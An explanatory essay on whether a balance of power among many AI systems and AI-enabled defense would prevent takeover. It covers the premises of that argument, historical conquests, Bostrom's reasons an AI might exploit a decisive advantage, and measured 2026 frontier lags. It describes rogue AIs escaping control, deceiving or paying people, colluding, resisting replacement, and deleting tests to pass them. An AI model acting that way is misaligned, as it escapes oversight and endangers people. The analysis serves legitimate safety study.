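# Balance of Power Among Many AI Systems and AI-Enabled Defense

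## What is the argument that many AI systems would keep each other in check?

Some people who expect advanced AI to go well argue that no single AI system could take over the world because many others would exist, most of them working for people. Together, these other systems would detect a dangerous system, resist it and repair the damage. The argument borrows from the idea of a balance of power among states, in which no state can dominate because the others can jointly resist it.

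The argument is that an AI system that escaped its owner's control and tried to spread would run into other AI systems guarding what it needs. It would need computers to run on, but a cloud provider's own AI would already have patched the flaw it could have used to break in, and would be monitoring the traffic. It would need money, but a bank's fraud-detection system would freeze the accounts it opened. If it ordered the DNA of a dangerous virus, a laboratory's screening system would reject the order. If it used force, it would face armies with AI of their own. Some of these defenses already exist. AI can now discover so many flaws in important software that developers have to use AI to find and patch them in time, which the essay *Could a company overpower nations* compares to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars.

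### Terms

An aligned AI system tries to do what the people it serves intend. If a programmer asks it to make a program pass its tests, it fixes the program. A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, and might delete the tests instead. A rogue system acts against human control. It may do so because it is misaligned or because a person directed it to, as when a criminal gang sends out an obedient system to copy itself across the internet. Defensive AI is AI that people use to prevent, detect, stop or repair harm done by other AI systems or by people using them. One example is a program that patches a hospital's network overnight.

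In a multipolar world, several AI systems, or the groups that run them, hold comparable power. Three rival companies and two governments with equally good systems would be an example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the opposite a singleton, a world with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be an AI that nobody can overrule or an elected world government. An actor reaches that position through a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it achieve complete world domination. A state that could disable all its rivals' weapons in one afternoon would have such a lead.

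### The five premises

Supporters seldom write the argument out in full. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. Many AI systems of similar ability will exist.
2. Enough of them will serve humans.
3. Defense will be about as strong as attack.
4. The defenders will be allowed and able to act.
5. The defenders will not fail together or collude.

The conclusion is that a takeover by one system is unlikely.

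A simple model shows how the argument's premises depend on each other. Suppose rogue systems have resources A, defensive systems have resources D, and it takes k units of defense to cancel one unit of attack. The defenders hold if D is at least k times A. When k is 1, they only have to match the attackers. When k is 20, countering a rogue faction with 2 percent of the world's AI resources takes another 40 percent, and nobody can contain a faction with 5 percent, because that would take 100 percent and only 95 remain. So defense can be somewhat weaker than attack if there are enough defenders to make up for it. But a system counts toward D only if it serves humans, if its owners and the law let it act, and if it doesn't fail at the same time as the others. The model also assumes that the contest lasts long enough for the defenders' resources to matter, so it doesn't cover a single attack that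 decides the outcome before anyone responds.

The full conclusion requires all five premises to be true. If each independently had a 90 percent chance of being true, all five would be true about 59 percent of the time. At 80 percent each, the figure would be about 33 percent. The premises are not really independent and each can hold to a degree, so these figures indicate only how strong the five premises are together.

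How much protection remains depends on which premise fails. If one system pulls far ahead, the others can't check it, and safety depends on whether that system is aligned and who commands it. If many systems exist but few serve humans, they may still stop one another from becoming a singleton, but people have lost control to the group. If attacking is easy, a rogue system can do terrible damage, though it might still fail to rule, since wrecking a society takes less than governing one. If defenders get permission to act too late, they can still help with recovery, provided enough survives. And if AI systems share flaws that make them fail together, having a hundred of them protects against misalignment little better than having one. They would still be useful against a lone human criminal, whose bad intentions don't affect other people's AI systems.

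### Where the argument comes from

The belief that many systems will be about equally able is older than the rest of the argument. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it online in late 2008 and later published their exchanges as a book. In a passage reproduced in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability", where "fast" meant weeks or hours. One system would improve itself until it was far smarter than anything else around. Hanson thought that AI would arrive as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes his view as one in which various people invent and improve technologies over decades or centuries, each invention gives others a starting point, and no single moment marks the change. If Hanson is right, no project gets very far ahead of its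 neighbors, but that doesn't settle whether the resulting systems would defend anyone.

That further claim got its best-known early statement in December 2015, when OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit research laboratory. The journalist Steven Levy asked its two chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whether giving their technology away would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most humans are good and collectively contain the bad ones, and that he expected "many, many AIs" to restrain the few people who misused the technology in the same way. He thought this much more likely than a future in which a single AI had a billion times the power of everything around it. Musk, whom Elektor Magazine quotes from the same interview, wanted AI to be an extension of each person, as email and phone apps already are, rather than "a large central intelligence".

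*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' private messages, which show that their main worry was monopoly. In June 2015 Altman described AI for individual empowerment to Musk as "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". In February 2016 Musk complained about the "one mind to rule the world philosophy" of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Greg Brockman, another founder, told a fact checker that March that many agents of about the same capability could keep any one bad actor in check, but added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. In Altman's answer, misalignment comes up only as something that might happen to a single dominant AI, while the many AIs resemble their users.

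In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander challenged that assumption. He wrote that if anybody, even Dr. Evil, had usable control over the first superintelligence, it would be better news than he expected. He feared a race between a "Dr. Good", who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and a "Dr. Amoral", who skips the tests. If Dr. Good publishes her discoveries along the way, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the machine on, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace. Alexander also thought a "hard takeoff" plausible, in which AI goes from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond the human level in about a month, leaving almost no time when everyone has their own AI. He granted that if progress were slow, there would probably be many AIs at about the same level, which people could adjust until the AIs cooperated, and that OpenAI's plan made most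 sense in that case.

OpenAI's founders partly conceded this point almost at once. On January 2, 2016, Musk received an email that cited Alexander's post and called the open approach dangerous. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) identifies the sender as Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Within an hour of receiving the email, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to Musk that a hard takeoff would make openness risky, and that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open". Everyone should benefit from AI, he wrote, but it was fine not to share the science. Musk answered "Yup". A company can still give many people access to capable systems this way, but it then decides what those systems may do, which is quite different from having independent AIs police one another.

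Alexander has also changed his view. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he explained that in OpenAI's early days he had pictured AI as algorithms that could leak and let anyone become a leading laboratory, but AI turned out to need enormous computing power. He now considers the takeover threat from open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) limited, because the best closed models stay about six months ahead. If the closed models were aligned, they would have those six months to warn people and prepare, though he adds that nobody currently knows how to align AI. His argument, too, now depends on the defenders being ahead of the systems they guard against rather than equal to them.

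Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, also relied on the good side having a lead. In January 2024 he told TIME that it must stay ahead by progressing, "and then it's my good AI against your bad AI". He expected smarter, good systems to confront badly behaved ones, much as police confront criminals. He proposed opening the technology as widely as possible, so that progress is fast and bad actors always trail. He also denied that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He argued that evolution gave that drive to humans, a social species, but not to orangutans, and that engineers would be stupid to build it into a machine.

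The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they wouldn't have in a world of open AI. LeCun replied that many Americans have access to very powerful weapons even though the police hold the legal monopoly. But an army can tolerate privately owned rifles because it far outguns their owners, and the dispute is over whether the good side's AI would have that large an advantage over everyone else's. Openness also works against the lead LeCun wants. The bad side can download anything the good side publishes the day it comes out, so any advantage has to come from numbers and computing power. Part of his confidence rested on the weakness of the systems of early 2024, which he said could only repeat public data. Two years later, Alexander described AI as very good at hacking, maybe superhuman. LeCun's general outlook hasn't changed. In a keynote at the 2026 UN Open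 Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he again made the case for openness and treated fears about AI as overblown.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, gives the most careful version of the argument in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), published on the blog Windows On Theory. His sixth thought is that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, because the damage an agent can do depends on its relative power. For example, North Korea might well have ruled the world two hundred years ago with its present arsenal, which includes an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, but today it is a poor pariah state. Barak accepts that a lone superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed. Where many actors have one, he suggests measuring intelligence roughly in computing power and asking how much of it goes to attack, how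 much to safety and how much to neutral, profit-driven work. He argues that order holds now because spending on policing and defense exceeds spending by criminals, terrorists and rogue states, and he expects this to continue if aligned AI outweighs unaligned AI in the same way.

Barak concedes that AI may amplify attackers more than defenders, which in the arithmetic above means a k greater than 1, but he argues that k stays within bounds. The difficulty of an attack may grow faster than its size, since killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. And in cases such as Pearl Harbor and the attacks of September 11, better information and better reasoning would often have helped the defender most. He therefore rejects Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilization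 unless governance became far stronger than it is now.

These reasons for optimism about k do little to show that D will be large. North Korea's neighbors had governments and armies before it had a bomb, but the aligned superintelligences in Barak's picture have not been built. He says in the same post that nobody knows how to make AI robustly follow its instructions when an adversary supplies part of the input. According to a one-line summary of his later post, *State of AI safety* (2026), models can now monitor other models, but this weakness against adversaries persists and society is still not ready.

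### Impossible, less likely or survivable

People who make this argument often slide between three conclusions, and each needs different evidence.

One version of the argument is that having many AIs makes takeover impossible. LeCun comes closest to this claim, since he called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterous". A single workable route to takeover would refute it. Proving it would require showing that its premises hold even in the worst case for as long as powerful AI exists, which no record of past safety could do.

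Altman's 2015 answer supports a weaker claim, that a world with many AIs is safer than a world with one. This could be true even if the danger remained severe, for example if having many AIs cut the chance of a takeover from 40 percent to 20. Having more developers also has two opposing effects. Each rogue system would have less power relative to the rest, which Altman stressed, but there would be more chances for a rogue to appear, which Alexander stressed. If each developer has a 2 percent chance of producing a rogue system, the chance of at least one rises from 2 percent with one developer to about 64 percent with fifty independent developers. Which effect matters more depends on how much harm a rogue can do from a weak position.

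Barak argues that a rogue superintelligence is survivable, though he says outright that safety is not guaranteed and that such a system could cause massive harm. His claim requires only that the damage be limited enough for people and working institutions to remain afterwards. A disaster that killed a million people would be consistent with this, but it would contradict the stronger claim that good AIs would prevent such a disaster. Barak still wants a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power to go to safety research, monitoring and mitigation at all times.

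### The main objections

- One system might improve itself so quickly, as Yudkowsky argued against Hanson, that nothing comparable exists when it acts.
- The goodwill of an AI's owner may not be enough to make the AI behave well, as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio pointed out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*.
- A rogue AI could choose a weapon that favors the attacker, and Bengio's example is a pathogen that it develops in silence and releases all at once.
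- Even if defenders keep infrastructure safe, human bodies remain a roughly fixed and very vulnerable target, a worry that appears in *Some thoughts on open-source AI*.
- Defenders that respect laws and human orders may lose to an attacker that ignores them, contrary to what the researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that humans can match any strategy of an unaligned AI and gain as much influence per unit of resources.
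- AI companies share training and alignment techniques, which may all fail in the same way, as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in *The Adolescence of Technology*.
- Balance among humans depends on limits that AI systems lack, according to Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*: a person can be in only one place at a time, coordinates unreliably with others, and dies.
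- The AIs might cooperate so well that they function as one, a concern of Yudkowsky's that Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) takes up, although the engineer Eric Drexler has argued that people can design systems so that collusion is hard.
- AI systems might respect checks and balances in their dealings with each other and still, as Bayesian Investor also suggests, treat humans as an unchecked government would.

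## Why has nobody taken over the world, and would the reasons hold for AI?

No person, company or state has ever ruled the whole world. Even the British Empire at its largest, around 1920, held only about a quarter of the world's land and people. Five checks explain much of this. Rulers need other people's cooperation, people die and can't copy themselves, large organizations are hard to coordinate, rivals ally against the strongest, and law and competition break up private power.

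Death and the difficulty of coordination would limit AI systems far less than they limit people. Rivals could still ally against a dangerous AI if they noticed it in time. How people build and deploy these systems largely determines whether an AI or its owner would need willing helpers, and whether the law could restrain either of them.

### The five checks

Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate, as Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because an elite unit would not storm the Russian parliament. AI could remove this check by replacing those people with systems loyal to one person. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if each copy by then needed no more computation than a human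 brain. A usurper wouldn't have to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

This danger doesn't require misaligned AI, because an obedient system is enough if it obeys the wrong person. Forethought therefore wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to ensure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. A rogue AI would also need people as long as only people can repair power stations and replace broken chips, though it might get their help by paying or deceiving them.

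Death ends a person's power even if no rival does. Alexander the Great died at 32, and his generals divided his empire. An AI model does not age, and it can run in many places at once. Forethought adds that a human dictator could use AI to keep pursuing the same goals far into the future. But developers often replace their models, so a model has a short working life unless it escapes, though its aims could continue if it passes them on to its successor.

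In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) explains that large organizations waste effort because selfish behavior is harder to spot among many members, some of whom benefit from hiding it, and because each added layer of management delays information. Wu accepts that an AI system could avoid most of this because its parts would share one goal. This is plausible if the parts are copies that all want the same state of the world, but less so if each copy wants resources for itself, because every new copy is then a competitor.

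In international relations theory, balancing is the tendency of states to arm or ally against a state that grows strong enough to threaten them all. They do so because no world government exists to protect them. European powers formed seven coalitions against France between 1792 and 1815, and the last two defeated Napoleon. But balancing can fail, because each state would prefer that others confront the strong state, and some join it to share the gains. In China, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BC.

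Balancing could work against an AI too. Wu argues that gaining the means to resist usually takes less time than gaining the means to dominate, so rivals often thwart a bid for control. States might also act early, and TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that they will threaten to sabotage any project that seems close to giving one country a monopoly on power. Both responses depend on seeing the threat. Neighbors notice when an army gathers at the border, but an AI could spread across rented servers and look harmless until it acted.

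Law and competition restrain companies. Standard Oil once refined about 90 percent of American oil, and the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911, five years after the government sued. The same methods work against an AI company that has offices, assets and executives. A rogue AI system has none of these, so a court could act only against its owner or whoever hosts it, and a five-year case might be far too slow. Competition restrains a leading developer only while rivals stay close behind.

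### Physical limits

An AI that had escaped all five checks would still need computers, electricity and factories. Wu estimates that the 2016 version of AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go, drew about 164,000 watts, while a human brain uses about 20. Hardware has become more efficient since, but large data centers still need power stations, and their owners still pay for the electricity. Discoveries also take time to become weapons. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, after a project that employed about 130,000 people at its peak. An AI might do the calculations in a day, but building factories and growing cell cultures would still take time.

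The reading guide *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who disputes the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. These physical limits support his view, but they apply mostly to an AI that builds its own industry. An AI that hijacked existing data centers or persuaded a government to build for it would avoid many of them. People might still notice the theft or the unusual orders, so detection is probably the most important remaining limit.

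### Conquests by small forces

Tiny forces have also sometimes defeated huge societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, perhaps a thousandth of what the Aztec capital could field, and the capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro began the conquest of the Inca Empire with fewer than two hundred men. Steel, horses and guns gave both forces an advantage in battle, but that advantage alone could not have defeated millions of people.

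Local allies supplied most of the Spaniards' strength. By one estimate, they made up 98 percent of Cortés's army, or about fifty for every Spaniard. Many came from peoples who hated Aztec rule and expected to gain from its fall. Pizarro arrived just after an Inca civil war and took the emperor hostage. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that the Spaniards' own accounts recast an exploitative project as a just war, so they need to be read with care.

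In the simple model above, the attackers' resources A and the defenders' resources D were fixed. Cortés began with a tiny A and increased it by recruiting from D. A rogue AI might do the same by advising one side in a war or political struggle until that side could not manage without it. It would then never have to face all of humanity at once.

The main objection to this comparison is that smallpox and other European diseases killed enormous numbers of people in the Americas and threw their governments into disorder, so the Spaniards may have merely finished off societies that were already collapsing. Disease surely helped them, but it can't explain what happened in Asia, where Europeans had no such advantage. Between 1507 and 1515 Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized the ports of Goa, Malacca and Hormuz and gained great power over trade in the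 Indian Ocean. In 1757 the East India Company, a private business, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey after its commander, Robert Clive, had persuaded the ruler's own general to change sides. Eight years later the company was collecting Bengal's taxes.

These conquerors took ports and provinces, but none came close to ruling the world. European empires covered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, when their lead in weapons and medicine had grown much larger, and even then several of them competed. Japan faced a similar gap in the 1850s and closed it within a few decades by adopting Western industry and weapons. It had time to learn, whereas Pizarro captured the Inca emperor at their first meeting. For AI, these cases suggest that a moderate advantage can be enough against divided opponents who don't yet understand what they are facing, but they give much less reason to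 think it would be enough against opponents with years to adapt.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not use them to rule the world. The military records suggest that the bombs weren't enough to do so. That is a simpler explanation than restraint, though some people take the episode as evidence that a leading power will hold back.

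According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012), a 1946 US war plan called for 196 atomic bombs when the country had nine. The planners had no reliable information about the stockpile. They also expected 113 Soviet divisions and 84 from Soviet satellite states to face 17 Western ones, and thought the Red Army would overrun most of Europe.

By early 1949, US war plans called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet industrial centers. A committee of officers (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) assessed the likely results in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, assuming that every bomb reached its target. They expected as many as 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity, but not a Soviet surrender. They thought most Soviet people would become more willing to fight, and that Soviet armies could still advance quickly into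 parts of Western Europe, though fuel shortages would weaken them later. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but they did not give it a decisive strategic advantage.

Moral restraint mattered too. According to the historian Gentile, attacking first went against a powerful American ideal, so leaders who favored a preventive war were often cryptic about it. President Eisenhower considered the option in 1953, after the monopoly had ended, and remarked, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Restraint later became what the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) calls the nuclear taboo, a set of moral, political and practical barriers to using the weapons. But nobody can tell whether restraint alone would have prevented an attack between 1945 and 1949, because American leaders never had an easy and reliable way to win.

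Today several states have nuclear weapons, which makes domination even harder. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the researcher Sam Winter-Levy and a co-author argued that even a 95 percent effective first strike would be a massive gamble. Against a rival with 300 warheads, it would leave 15. The threat of retaliation restrains governments because they have cities to lose. It might not restrain a rogue AI, although the AI would lose the data centers and power stations it ran on.

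### Would an AI hold back?

Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* summarizes Bostrom's reasons for thinking that an AI with a decisive advantage would be less inhibited about using it than a human group. One is that an AI might be more willing to take risks. Few people would stake everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, because a second house is worth less to them than the first. Nor would a state risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of ten times as much. But an AI might value every additional unit of resources equally. Both bets would then be worth as much to it as what it already had, since 0.5 × 2 and 0.1 × 10 both equal 1, and it would gamble if the odds were slightly better.

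People also obey moral rules, settle for results that are good enough, and fear that a revolution will turn out badly. Bostrom thinks an AI might lack the first two habits, and that a superintelligent one would have less reason to fear a bad outcome because it could predict the outcome better.

His most interesting reason is that conspirators have to fear each other. Suppose that 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and exclude the other 40. Then 35 of the 60 can exclude 25 of their partners, and 20 of the 35 can exclude 15 more. Anyone who joins the plot may be its next victim, which gives everyone a reason to defend the existing rules. A single AI has no partners to fear, and a human leader whose staff and soldiers are all loyal AI systems has few, so AI could remove this deterrent for people too.

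Finally, Bostrom points to the mass killing that world conquest would have required in the late 1940s. A state or AI that could disarm everyone else without hurting anybody would find conquest much more tempting.

An AI's restraint would therefore depend on how it is designed. Wu objects that an AI with several goals may choose a plan that serves them jointly without controlling the world. Developers could also train systems to refuse to help with any seizure of power, as Forethought recommends, and a system that reliably refused would be more restrained than many generals have been. But nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a system will reliably refuse. And an AI that expected its developers to retrain or replace it would have less to lose than the United States had in 1945, so it might accept much worse odds of success.

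### Brin's reciprocal accountability

The science fiction writer David Brin wants to rebuild the human checks deliberately. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that powerful people have only ever been restrained by making them compete in arenas such as markets, courts, science and elections, where each has a reason to expose the others' cheating. He calls this reciprocal accountability. He expects that people will soon be too slow to catch a cheating AI, so he wants AI systems to catch one another.

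For this to work, Brin says, each advanced AI must be a distinct individual and about as strong as its rivals. He proposes that each keep a "Soul Kernel", a piece of identifying software, in specific hardware. The AI could work anywhere, but customers and rivals could query the kernel to verify its identity, and would refuse to do business with any AI that failed the check. Less capable systems would need a registered AI to vouch for them. An AI that exposed another's wrongdoing would earn more memory or processing power. Restating the proposal in Reason (2024), Brin compares it to the way people already set lawyers against each other.

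The scheme is attractive because the watchers would improve along with the systems they watched, and because nobody would have to list every kind of bad behavior in advance. But Brin admits, "I don't know that it will work." Lawyers can only make accusations, and they rely on courts to decide cases and on police to enforce the decisions with force that the losing side can't match. Brin declines to say what the courts for AI would look like and relies heavily on boycotts, which hurt an AI that needs customers but not one that steals what it needs. The rewards work only while people control the memory and processing power they are handing out, and rivals might gain more from covering for each other than from informing. Brin also assumes that the systems are roughly equal, but one far ahead of the others could ignore their accusations.

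His most useful idea may be the fixed identity. A person has one body, which others can recognize, question and lock up, and human systems of accountability assume this. AI systems will have no fixed identity unless their developers and hosting companies build one in.

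## How far ahead are the leading AI systems?

In December 2026, the best public AI models are months ahead of their closest competitors, and no public measurement shows a lead of years. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is the strongest released model, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly behind it. Chinese developers, who also make the best open-weight models, usually match the best American models about four to eight months later.

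These figures cover only released models. Anthropic and OpenAI both have stronger models that the public can't use, and a few companies own much of the computing power that all such models need. The premise that many AI systems of similar ability will exist is therefore roughly true of released models, but less true once unreleased models and ownership of computing power are considered.

### The measured gaps

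A frontier lag is how long a given follower takes to match the first system to reach a capability. If an American model is the first to reach a certain score on a test in January and a Chinese model reaches it in July, the lag is six months. The lag depends on the test, because a model can be good at mathematics and poor at hacking.

The research organization Epoch AI therefore combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index currently draws on 59 benchmarks and includes scores for 264 models. It uses a statistical method called item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this method can score a model even if it has been tested on only some of the benchmarks.

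Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) uses a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The company Artificial Analysis publishes another general score, the Intelligence Index, which yaroslavvb (2026) used to calculate lags in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

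| Follower and leader | Period | Lag in months | Source and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind US models | Average since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI, general index |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese) behind the frontier | April 2026 | About 8 | CAISI, general tests |
| GLM-5.2 (Chinese) behind US models | June 2026 | About 6 | CAISI, general tests |
| GLM-5.2 behind US models | June 2026 | About 4 | CAISI, hacking tests |
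| Open-weight models behind closed models | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI, general index |
| GLM-5.2 behind closed models | June 2026 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb, Intelligence Index |
| Open-weight models behind closed models | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 | UK AISI, hacking tests |
| Open-weight models behind closed models | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI, hacking index |

The Chinese and open-weight figures overlap because the best open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. Epoch's average lag for Chinese models is longer mainly because it goes back to 2023 and includes a 14-month lag.

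It is hard to tell whether followers are catching up. Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at three months in October 2025, so the lag has since grown slightly on its general index. On UK AISI's hacking tests, the lag shrank from its range of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Forecasts also differ. In November 2026, Ahmed warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might soon trail by up to nine months.

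Nobody can yet say how many months the second-best model is behind the best, because a lag can be measured only once the follower catches up. Willison (2026) reported in November that Astra was scoring a little below Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks, and Artificial Analysis also ranked Astra second. Past results give a rough idea of the gap. Since 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each been slightly ahead of the trend in Epoch's index at some times and six or seven months behind it at others, so the top companies have probably been within a few months of each other most of the time.

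### Why months, scores and power differ

News reports often give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage. The Stanford AI Index for 2026 put it at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *China narrows the AI gap with the US*, reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figures of 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October. These are differences in test scores, which can't be converted directly into a lead in months or years. They also shrink when a test becomes too easy, because all the good models then score close to 100.

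Even on a single index, a lead measured in points can look larger or smaller than the same lead measured in months. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models trailed closed models by an average of 8 points in early 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also found that the best models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take about seven months, yet the measured lag was four months. The 8-point gap and the four-month lag can both be right, because the lag is the time since a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score, while the score gap compares the open-weight model with the best closed model now. When the best closed score jumps suddenly, the score gap widens at once, but the lag grows only if open-weight models are slow to improve.

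In June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, and nobody knew how long a Chinese model would take to match that. By August 18 GLM-5.3 had reached 60 and was level with another Chinese model, Kimi K3, as SemiAnalysis notes. That took a little over two months, assuming that Artificial Analysis hadn't changed its scoring in between.

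AI systems with equal scores can still differ in power. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with the strongest American models at turning known software flaws into working attacks. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the American models completed 28.5.

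Small differences in per-step reliability become large differences on long tasks. Suppose one system succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time and another 90 percent of the time. If a task has 30 steps and any failure ends it, the first system finishes about 21 percent of the time and the second about 4 percent, a fivefold difference. But the weaker system may still be dangerous if its owner can run it many times. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, although the simulated network had no active defenders.

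Power also depends on how many copies of a model a group can run. Two groups with the same model have the same score, but if one has a hundred times as many chips, it can run about a hundred times as many copies.

### The models that companies haven't released

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before it is trained to solve problems and act as an assistant, so lower is better. The charts in his *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2 on a general measure of ability, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

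OpenAI had published similar data two weeks earlier, which also included an unreleased model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) saw a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the unreleased model.

Public rankings understate a lead whenever the leader holds its models back longer than the follower does. Suppose a follower appears to be four months behind, but the leader kept its model private for three months and the follower released its own after two weeks. The real lag is 4 + 3 − 0.5, or six and a half months. If both hold their models back equally long, the public lag is accurate.

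A private lead of a few months may also matter more than it used to. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Part of this could be a quirk of the measurement, since OpenAI tested its models on a fairly small body of text.

Loss figures can't show which company is ahead, because each company measures loss on its own text and divides that text into units in its own way. They also don't reflect the effects of later training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a gap of about a year and a half at Epoch's usual rate of progress.

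### What helps followers catch up

Published research is the oldest way for AI developers to learn from their competitors. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and every competitor could use it. Employees also take unpublished knowledge with them when they leave a company. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic's best public model now outscores OpenAI's.

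A follower can also narrow the gap by learning from the leader's released models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers, which is cheaper than working out how to produce them from scratch. DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1 model in January 2025, using R1's answers to improve much smaller models. A company can also distill a competitor's model by sending it huge numbers of questions, but only once the competitor has given somebody access to it. Distillation therefore does little to help followers match unreleased models.

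Theft could close the gap in a day, because a model's weights are just a large file. When Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, somebody posted the weights online about a week later. Open-weight developers publish their weights deliberately. GLM-5.3's license, for example, lets anyone use and modify the model. At one byte per parameter, its 320 billion parameters fit on a portable hard drive.

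Training a model of a given ability also takes less computation each year. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that better algorithms reduce the amount needed about sixfold a year. At that rate, a follower with 1/R of the leader's computation would match the leader's present model after log R / log 6 years. That is about seven months with a third of the leader's computation and about 15 months with a tenth.

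This calculation assumes that the follower learns the better algorithms as soon as they exist, which it often can't. Kaplan wrote that the recent growth in what models can do has come mostly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates were typically too high. Vladimir Nesov notes, in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, that the largest models, such as Fable, may still have used more.

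For backslashN, this is bad news because plans to limit dangerous AI by monitoring large computing clusters could miss smaller ones that have the right algorithms. It also means that a company can pull ahead without buying more chips, as long as it keeps its algorithms secret, and that people who estimate its lead by counting chips would get it wrong. Anthropic may be an example. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their data.

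### What keeps power concentrated

Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it to test new algorithms as well as to train and run finished models. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some algorithms also work well only at large scale. In his hypothetical example, one technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A small laboratory could learn such a technique from a published paper and gain almost nothing from it.

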